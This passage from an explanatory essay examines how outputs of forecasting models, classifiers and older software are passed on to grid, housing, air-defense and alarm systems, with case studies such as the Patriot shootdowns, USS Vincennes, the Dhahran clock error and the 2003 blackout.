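The older rule now relies on a single label for the day instead of a fixed error, and reducing hourly predictions to one label can lose information even when the predictions are good. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) gives the example of March 16, 2026, when MISO's model rated the peak hour as medium but nine other hours as high. MISO's newer rule counts all 24 hours and labeled the day high, whereas a rule that looked only at the peak would have labeled it medium. Campbell also calls traditional load forecasting "no longer sustainable"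 in a changeable environment. A related MISO program switches forecast suppliers when a wind or solar forecast is missing, unstable or poor.

ERCOT is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), where it reports using learned forecasts for battery charge and large flexible loads but warns that models need continual tuning because the grid keeps changing. It also acknowledges that setting reserve quantities once a year could at times underestimate the grid's needs.

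In July 2026 ERCOT disclosed an error much like the one in the worked example. *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) explains that ERCOT had incorrectly processed and aligned forecast-error data in the model that sets two types of reserve. The model therefore used too low a figure for uncertainty, and ERCOT had apparently bought less reserve that year than its approved method required. ERCOT calls the model probabilistic, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was learned.

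The shortfall may have done little harm. A year earlier, the grid's independent market monitor had argued in *Comments on ERCOT's 2026 AS Methodology* (IMM, 2025) that the plan would buy 133 percent more reserves than the reliability standard required. Much of the dispute was about which forecast error to count. The monitor used the error in forecasts made one hour ahead, while ERCOT used forecasts made six hours ahead, which are usually less accurate. ERCOT (2025) defended the larger quantities by pointing to plant failures and the growing effect of weather forecast errors as it adds wind and solar power. A reserve rule therefore needs to specify how far ahead the forecast was made as well as how wrong it tends to be.

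### Neural networks that propose a dispatch

A learned component can also propose how much power each plant should produce. Operators normally calculate this by solving an optimal power flow problem, which looks for the cheapest combination of plant outputs that meets demand, satisfies the physical equations of the network, and keeps generators, lines and voltages within their limits. Solving it repeatedly for a large grid is slow, so researchers train neural networks on solved examples to approximate the answer almost at once. A conventional solver checks that the limits hold before it reports success, but a neural network gives an answer whether or not they do.

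Low average cost error is weak evidence that a solution is physically possible. *A Learning-boosted Quasi-Newton Method for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) tested networks of four sizes. On the largest, with 1,354 buses (connection points), the cost of the proposed solutions was on average within 1.16 percent of the best known. But their mean violation of the power-flow equations was 9.95 per unit (relative to a reference value for the grid), compared with 0.05 on a 30-bus network. Clipping the outputs kept each variable within its bounds but could not make the variables satisfy the equations together.

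Many small violations can have the same average as a few large ones, so an average does not show how often a proposal breaks a limit. A measured frequency would also depend on which load patterns the researchers sampled. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) therefore searched for the worst case. It rewrote a trained neural network as an optimization problem and solved for the input that would cause the largest violation, which gives the exact maximum for the chosen range of inputs. Networks that had performed well on average could still produce substantial violations. For transmission lines, 24 of 35 worst cases were on a line next to the slack bus, the point in the model that absorbs any mismatch between supply and demand. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) found that random testing missed the worst violations.

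Training can reduce a neural network's violations of generator limits. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added a penalty for breaking these limits and cut the worst generator violation by at least 25 percent, using a simplified version of the power-flow equations. Another approach is to repair the network's proposed solution afterward, for example by giving it to a conventional solver as a starting point. This can bring the solution back within the limits, but it uses some of the time the neural network saved.

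*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that needs no separate repair step. Its neural network moves toward a solution in small steps, using new measurements or a fresh power-flow calculation as it goes. The method bounds the largest violation of the grid's limits, so engineers can tighten those limits by that amount during training. If a line can carry 100 MW and the bound is 2 MW, they train the network to stay below 98 MW.

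Such guarantees cover only the range of loads and the grid layout that the engineers specified. They may not apply when a line is out of service or demand follows an unusual pattern. ERCOT lists learned power flow as a potential use, so the evidence comes from test networks rather than an operating grid.

### Zillow Offers

The property company Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes at a profit. The business depended on forecasting prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Zillow's home-value estimates came from machine-learning models, but accounts of the business's failure do not separate the models' errors from staff decisions about what to offer.

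Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter (Zillow, 2021). The write-down comes to roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. Zillow closed its home-buying business and planned to cut a quarter of its staff.

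The rival explanation is that Zillow ran the business badly. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company blamed a renovation backlog and limited operating capacity when it paused new purchases in October. Zillow had bought three times as many homes as it sold, and the business needed a great deal of capital. Those were choices about scale, and a smaller program would have lost less.

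A backlog delays sales and adds costs, but it does not fully explain the write-down, which Zillow attributed specifically to purchase prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the labor shortage was only partly to blame and that Zillow had misread the pandemic housing market. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company anticipated. Barton had reasons to prefer that explanation to one that blamed management, but it matches how Zillow accounted for the write-down.

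The backlog and the forecasts also affected each other. A home that waits longer for renovation needs a longer-range forecast, which is usually less accurate. Errors shared by the whole market do not cancel out across thousands of homes, just as the industry risk in the AXA Rosenberg example did not cancel out across 100 oil companies.

A buyer can also overpay when the forecasts are right on average. Suppose offers equal the estimated value, the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percent, and owners accept only offers above their home's true value. The buyer then overpays by an average of 4 percent, because owners reject the offers that are too low. Nobody has shown how much of Zillow's loss came from this effect, but a buying rule based on the model's average test error would not account for it. Most likely, forecast errors caused the losses on individual homes and business decisions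 made the total so large.

### Prediction intervals and their limits

A forecaster can pass along a prediction interval with its forecast. This is a range with a stated probability of containing the true value, called its coverage. The National Academies committee describes conformal prediction as one way to produce such ranges, and it can be added to an existing forecasting model.

The simplest version of conformal prediction takes *n* past forecasts that were not used in training and sorts their errors by size, smallest first. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the position of the error to use as *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 740 MW, a forecast of 30,000 MW becomes a range from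 29,260 to 30,740 MW.

This works if the next error is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error then has at least a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the model doesn't have to be good, since a bad model gets wider intervals.

A lockdown or a record storm breaks exchangeability. In the worked example, 740 MW covers 90 percent of errors when the standard deviation is 450 MW, but only about 59 percent when it doubles. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on language models, shows that, apart from a small correction for sample size, coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the doubled standard deviation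 it is about 0.32, so guaranteed coverage is only about 58 percent. The bound is of little help in advance, because an operator would have to know how different tomorrow's errors will be.

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites one study in which conformal intervals meant to cover 90 percent of prices covered 89.5 to 90.3 percent. Another method's intervals were narrower but covered 80.9 percent. In a second study, coverage fell to about 74 percent, against a target of 80 percent, after conditions changed. Feedback from recent errors restored the coverage.

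A simple form of feedback widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. For a 10 percent miss rate, an operator could add 90 MW after a miss and subtract 10 MW otherwise, so the changes balance when one forecast in ten misses. But because the adjustment can only follow the errors, it could meet its target over a year while missing every hour of a two-day storm. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a small miss and a severe one count equally toward coverage, although they leave the operator with very different shortages. An operator would need a separate limit on the size of the misses and a scheduling program that can use a range instead of a single number.

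Feedback also depends on how soon the true value is known. A grid operator can compare a forecast with actual demand within hours. Zillow could have to wait months for a sale price, and it bought about 105 homes a day in its last full quarter of purchases.

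## Classifications passed to air defense procedures

An air defense crew may have about a minute to act on a label such as "hostile", and may learn that the label was wrong only after shooting down a friendly aircraft. The best-documented mistakes of this kind involve hand-written software, but a learned classifier would pass its output to much the same firing procedures.

### From radar track to missile launch

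Tracking software joins successive radar echoes from one object into a track, which has a number, a position, an altitude, a speed and a heading. Classification software compares the track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. The system also transmits a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should send back the right answer. A screen then shows the crew a symbol for the type of object. Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may fire, determine what the crew may do next.

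A graded judgment can become a yes or no at several of these steps. A program that tests whether an object's speed and rate of descent lie within fixed limits will give the same symbol to a track that closely matches a missile and one that only just does. IFF loses information differently. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the code. A missing reply could come from an enemy, a broken transponder, a wrong code or a fault in the equipment that sent the query, and it looks the same to the crew in each case.

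### Base rates and the decision to fire

Suppose a radar is following 1,000 tracks and 10 of them are hostile. A classifier catches 99 percent of hostile tracks and mislabels 1 percent of the others. On average it will flag 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks and 9.9 of the 990 others, so an alarm is as likely to be false as true. Someone who knew only that the classifier was "99 percent accurate" would probably expect one alarm in a hundred to be false.

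The decision to fire also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the harm from letting a hostile object through and *F* the harm from shooting down a friendly one. The expected harm is *pM* from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* from firing, so firing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50 percent. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, it falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Because *p* depends partly on how much friendly traffic is in the air, the same classifier output can justify firing in one setting and holding fire in another.

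| Friendly tracks per hostile track | Chance that an alarm is true | Better choice if both mistakes cost the same | Better choice if a missed attack costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Fire | Fire |
| 99 | 50% | Either | Fire |
| 4,000 | 2.4% | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The last row roughly describes what Patriot, a US Army missile system, faced during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

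A crew can also wait for more evidence, an option the formula leaves out. Waiting makes sense if the next few seconds are likely to change the classification and the crew can survive the delay.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot had no learned component in 2003; its software classified tracks by written rules. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where objects are harder to tell apart.

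The Army originally told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but he says his arguments had no effect.

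In 2003, Patriot units had orders to defend against ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a battery could be expected to fire on an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for a missile, which happened twice.

The first case was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and the aircraft did not respond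 to an IFF query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed separately:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not show every such failure. Aircrews had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that the IFF had failed.
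- The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A complete power failure would have silenced both modes, but the inquiry still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
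- The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The crew complied with the rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, and they had no independent way to tell whether it was.

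The rules also gave a missing IFF reply too much weight. If 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply and no enemy object ever replies, a ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile would produce 40 friendly aircraft without a reply for every enemy missile. The true failure rate may have been higher, since the Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted mode "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

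After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode the system needed only a ready launcher to fire, and the first one available did. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

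An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had predicted such accidents, so he had a stake in that reading. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Even so, it is hard to blame one person for the ambiguity in the order. "Ready" described a launcher's state, and its effect depended on a mode setting that the order did not mention.

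Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them against coalition aircraft. Measured against 41,000 flights, that is one mistaken shootdown in about 20,000, which sounds like an excellent record. Measured against the number of times Patriot crews engaged a target, it is nearly one in five. (Many flights never came near a battery, and others passed several, so the first figure is only a rough guide.)

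After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so the rule protected aircraft by giving up much of the missile defense. It was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews need to question the system, but he doubts that people can watch a screen for hours and then step in correctly within a minute. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Tornado case supports his view, since a human crew made the decision to fire based on a symbol and a missing reply.

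### A changed track number aboard USS Vincennes

A classification can also go wrong because people lose track of which object it belongs to. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, tracking and weapons control, was rule-based and had no learned component.

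The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains how the airliner's track number changed. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, tracked it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept the frigate's number for the airliner, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* then asked for an update on 4474, the number he knew. He was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

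Merging duplicate tracks is useful because otherwise one aircraft could appear on the screen as two, but the system should not have reused the old number while people were still using it to refer to the airliner. In Tempe, Uber's software kept following the same woman but discarded her earlier positions each time her label changed, whereas the software aboard the *Vincennes* still had the airliner's history but returned another aircraft's when the captain asked about 4474. A system could avoid this by leaving a dropped number unused for a while, or by answering queries about it with a notice that the track's number had changed.

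It is uncertain how much the swap contributed to the decision to fire. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines it as one possible explanation for the confusion over whether the airliner was climbing or descending. The official investigation found that the crew had also misread the aircraft's speed, bearing and transponder signals, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. A changed number could explain the error about altitude, but not the misread transponder signals.

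The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because he saw a steady climb and none of the radar emissions he would expect from an F-14 fighter. But he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture, so he did not pass on his assessment. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the *Vincennes* had by then evaluated the Airbus as a diving F-14.

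### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew of two ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

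The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. The *Gettysburg*'s crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly" and later mistook the first one for an anti-ship cruise missile.

Several sources that could have corrected the classifications were unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system had failed intermittently in different ways and sometimes displayed stale data. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also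 having radar trouble.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was faulty. The crews in 2003 and 2024 drew much the same conclusion from a missing friendly identification, although the fault was in the Tornado in the first case and in the ship in the second. If the *Gettysburg*'s screens had marked IFF as unavailable, the operators would have had no reason to infer anything about the jets from the missing identification.

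Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, although someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

Investigators put most of the blame on the *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer, whom the Navy relieved the following month. They found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, too little challenge from the crew and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous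 45 days with the carrier group.

That summary does not mention the equipment. But a Navy officer told The War Zone and other outlets that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. Another officer said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The captain may well have had enough evidence to hold fire, as the investigators concluded, but a fleet-wide fault could mislead other crews whatever happens to one captain. The released findings describe ordinary software faults and no learned component, although the Navy redacted much of the report.

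### The losses of 2026

The 2026 incident is much less well documented. On the morning of March 2, in the first days of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake and that it was investigating (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)).

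The term "air defenses" can include fighters as well as missile batteries. Within a day, unnamed sources told reporters that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Bystanders had also filmed what The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes as an engagement between aircraft.

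The evidence therefore suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es, but neither government appears to have published its findings. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or who authorized the shots. In December 2026, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

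On December 4, 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that two days later CENTCOM gave the preliminary cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit it. Iranian drone and missile launches had preceded the incident, and a full investigation is under way. The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which could describe a pilot's mistake, a software error or a bad handoff between them.

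New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treats the F-15E losses as a warning about automated weapons. It argues that expensive systems with built-in safeguards still failed, and that militaries are about to give AI a larger role. But it offers no evidence that a learned component was involved, and it concedes that the cause could have been software, human error or both. It also says that the general consensus blamed a Patriot battery, but the reporting on the Kuwaiti fighter has since weakened that theory.

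The article's broader concern is reasonable, since the Patriot shootdowns show that a crew can follow its training and still kill friendly airmen because the software gave it a wrong label. Kuwait is poor evidence, because nobody has publicly established whether there was a wrong label or what produced it. If a pilot fired after looking at the wrong aircraft, a ban on learned components would have made no difference. No published evidence shows that such a component was present, but one may have been, since militaries disclose little about their targeting software.

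### What a learned classifier would change

A learned classifier could reduce some of these errors by weighing many features of a track together, instead of testing each one against a fixed limit, and by reporting a graded score. But the meaning of the score depends on the mix of examples in the classifier's training data, and a firing procedure could easily use it incorrectly.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, and its scores are well calibrated on that mix. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that the track is hostile. If friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1 in operation, the same score means odds of 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance. At 4,000 to 1, the odds fall to 99 to 4,000, or a 2.4 percent chance. These figures assume that each kind of track looks the same in operation as in training. The classifier would meet its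 specification in all three settings, but a rule that allowed firing above 0.95 would be reasonable in only some of them. The interface would have to pass along the assumed mix with the score, and someone would have to update the expected mix as a raid began or friendly aircraft returned.

Engineers would also find it harder to inspect a learned component's criteria. The Tornado inquiry could look at Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile and say that it should have been narrower. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) explains that the US Navy's weapons-safety reviewers require a detailed code check for critical functions, which is impractical for a machine-learning model. The paper lists 31 possible root causes of failure, including a lack of rare examples in the training data. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, descending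 toward a battery, is one such example.

They also point out, correctly, that 90 percent accuracy is not good enough for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. But they then wrongly treat it as a 10 percent chance of targeting a hospital or church. That chance depends on which mistakes make up the 10 percent and on how many steeples there are for each launcher. If launchers are rare, most of the objects the classifier labels as launchers could be something else.

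Nagy and Miller also imagine a problem with updates, in which a ship downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The transfer breaks off several times, and the checksums that should reveal a damaged file go missing. The weapon may then behave differently, and the crew has no way to check. In 2024 the *Gettysburg*'s new shift did not even know about a fault that others on board had already noticed.

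They propose putting a person into the process. Under the Navy's rules, this lowers the function's criticality rating, so the model no longer needs the code check. In their delivery robot example, the user can cancel an action, switch to a conventional method or change the required probability of success. An adjustable threshold would suit air defense well because the right value changes with the traffic.

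Hawley's experience suggests that the lower rating could be misleading. He complains that the military often treats a requirement for human control as met when a person is at the console. That person reduces the risk only if they have enough time and some evidence from outside the classifier. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, no IFF reply and no view of the wider airspace. If a better-trained model had replaced Patriot's written rules, they would have faced the same decision whenever the model was wrong.

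## Timing and volume of what is passed

A value can be accurate when one component sends it and wrong by the time another uses it, like the stale identification data aboard the *Gettysburg*. For a moving object, the position error is roughly its speed multiplied by the age of the data. A jet flying at 250 meters a second is a kilometer away from where a four-second-old report puts it. (A delay inside a control loop can also make the loop swing back and forth.)

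Too few or too many messages can also cause problems. An older system may treat silence as a sign that all is well when the sender has stopped working. Or the sender may produce messages faster than the receiver can process them, and the messages become outdated while they wait.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the area never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a timing error in the battery's software. Like the 2003 version, this software had no learned component.

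After Patriot's radar first detected an object, the software predicted where the object would be a moment later and searched for it only within the range gate, a small window around that position. If the radar detected the object there, the software confirmed it as a target; otherwise, it discarded the first detection as spurious.

The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third, and Patriot's 24-bit registers cut off the remaining digits. The stored value was 209,715/2,097,152, while an exact tenth would be 209,715.2/2,097,152. The clock therefore lost 0.2/2,097,152, or about 0.000000095 seconds, with every tenth of a second it counted. In 100 hours it counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, so the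 total error was

3,600,000 × 0.2/2,097,152 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 meters, which corresponds to a target speed of about 2,000 meters a second. (At the Scud speed the GAO gives elsewhere, about 1,676 meters a second, the shift would be about 575 meters.)

The slow clock did harm because Patriot's software had been only partly updated, as the numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion so that Patriot could cope with fast ballistic missiles, but they had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The prediction used the interval between two radar pulses, and the software subtracted a time produced by the old conversion from one produced by the new, which left the whole error in the result. Using the old conversion for both times would have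 been safer, because both would have been wrong by the same amount and the subtraction would have removed the error.

The designers had also expected crews to move the battery often and run it for a few hours at a time. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Two weeks earlier, Israeli users had reported that the range gate shifted by 20 percent of its width after eight hours. At that rate, it shifts by half its width in 20 hours, which puts a target expected at the center at the edge. Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer took about a minute and would have reset the clock to zero, so stating a number of hours in the warning could have prevented the loss. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26.

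### Silent alarms before the 2003 blackout

The blackout of August 14, 2003, cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. No learned component contributed to it. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on an alarm program to alert them when a line or power plant went out of service. At 2:14 p.m. the program stalled while processing an alarm, and new alarms accumulated until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The operators saw no error message, and the absence of alarms looked the same as normal operation.

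The server that ran the alarm program failed at 2:41. A backup took over the program, which was still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 3:08. The server seemed to be working, but the alarm program was still stalled, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines touched trees and shut down. People at neighboring organizations called to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators gave more weight to their own screens, which showed no alarms. They did not realize that the alarms had failed until about 3:42.

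MISO, which oversaw reliability in the area, separately lost the use of its state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. Shortly after noon, the estimator stopped producing usable results because it still listed an Indiana line as in service after the line had gone out. An analyst corrected the entry, but he had switched off the program's automatic five-minute runs while troubleshooting and forgot to switch them back on. After MISO staff noticed this at about 2:40 p.m., the estimator failed again because of outdated information about another line. It was fully working again at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade of failures began. In the meantime, MISO could not properly check which further losses the grid would survive.

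Better information would have been useful because operators could still have acted on it. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the cascade could have prevented the blackout. But it also blamed FirstEnergy for not trimming trees and not understanding the weaknesses of its own grid, so working alarms might not have been enough.

A receiver can treat silence as a sign of failure if it knows how often messages normally arrive. Suppose a control room gets an average of ten routine messages an hour at random times. The probability of half an hour without any is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent, so a timer that raises a warning after 30 quiet minutes would seldom give a false alarm. Another method is a heartbeat, a short message that the sender transmits every few seconds to show that it is running. The heartbeat has to depend on the function being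 monitored. At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat from the restarted server would have given false reassurance, whereas a test alarm that had to reach an operator's screen would have revealed the fault.

A learned component can introduce this problem into a system that never had it. In the train example, the old light-beam sensor reported "blocked" whenever light stopped reaching the receiver. If the lamp burned out, the train stopped, which was inconvenient but safe. The obstacle detector, however, stops the train only when it sends a high score. If it crashes and the adapter treats the missing score as zero, the braking program receives "clear". If the camera freezes on an image of an empty track, the failure is worse because the detector keeps sending new, confident scores for the old image.

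### Queue arithmetic

Suppose a company's testing and approval process can handle 100 software changes a day. If changes arrive at random times and take varying amounts of work, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to completion as 1/(*c* − *a*) days, where *c* is the daily capacity (here 100) and *a* is the average number arriving each day.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to completion | Average number in the process |
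|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| 120 | Keeps growing | Rises by 20 a day |

If a process can handle 100 changes a day, an increase in arrivals from 80 to 95 a day, which is less than a fifth, makes the average change take four times as long. Busy periods create a backlog, and a process with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear it. At 120 changes a day, the backlog keeps growing and reaches about 600 changes, or six days' work, after 30 days. Even if arrivals then fall back to 80 a day, clearing the backlog takes another 30 days.

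Managers who see the backlog growing can hire people, postpone less urgent changes or spend less time on each one. To handle 120 changes a day with the same staff, they have to cut the time per change by a sixth. If they take that time from testing, the process appears to keep up, but more faulty changes get through.

### The bank and NSA outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 several large American institutions had outages within a week, and people in banking and government blamed this kind of overload. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in existing software. Each flaw needs a patch, a code change that removes it, and a patch can break something else. The models are the learned components here, and the older system is the procedures staff use to test, approve and install patches.

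The rise in volume is the best-documented change. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

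Suppose each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important at a given company. With 170 independent fixes the chance of at least one breakage is about 16 percent, and with 1,400 it is about 75 percent. Fixes can also interfere with each other. The number of possible pairs rises from about 14,000 to about 979,000, so a test plan that covers pairs becomes 68 times as long, although the number of fixes has risen only eightfold. (A company that doesn't use all of the software needs fewer fixes, and Microsoft tests its own updates before it releases them.)

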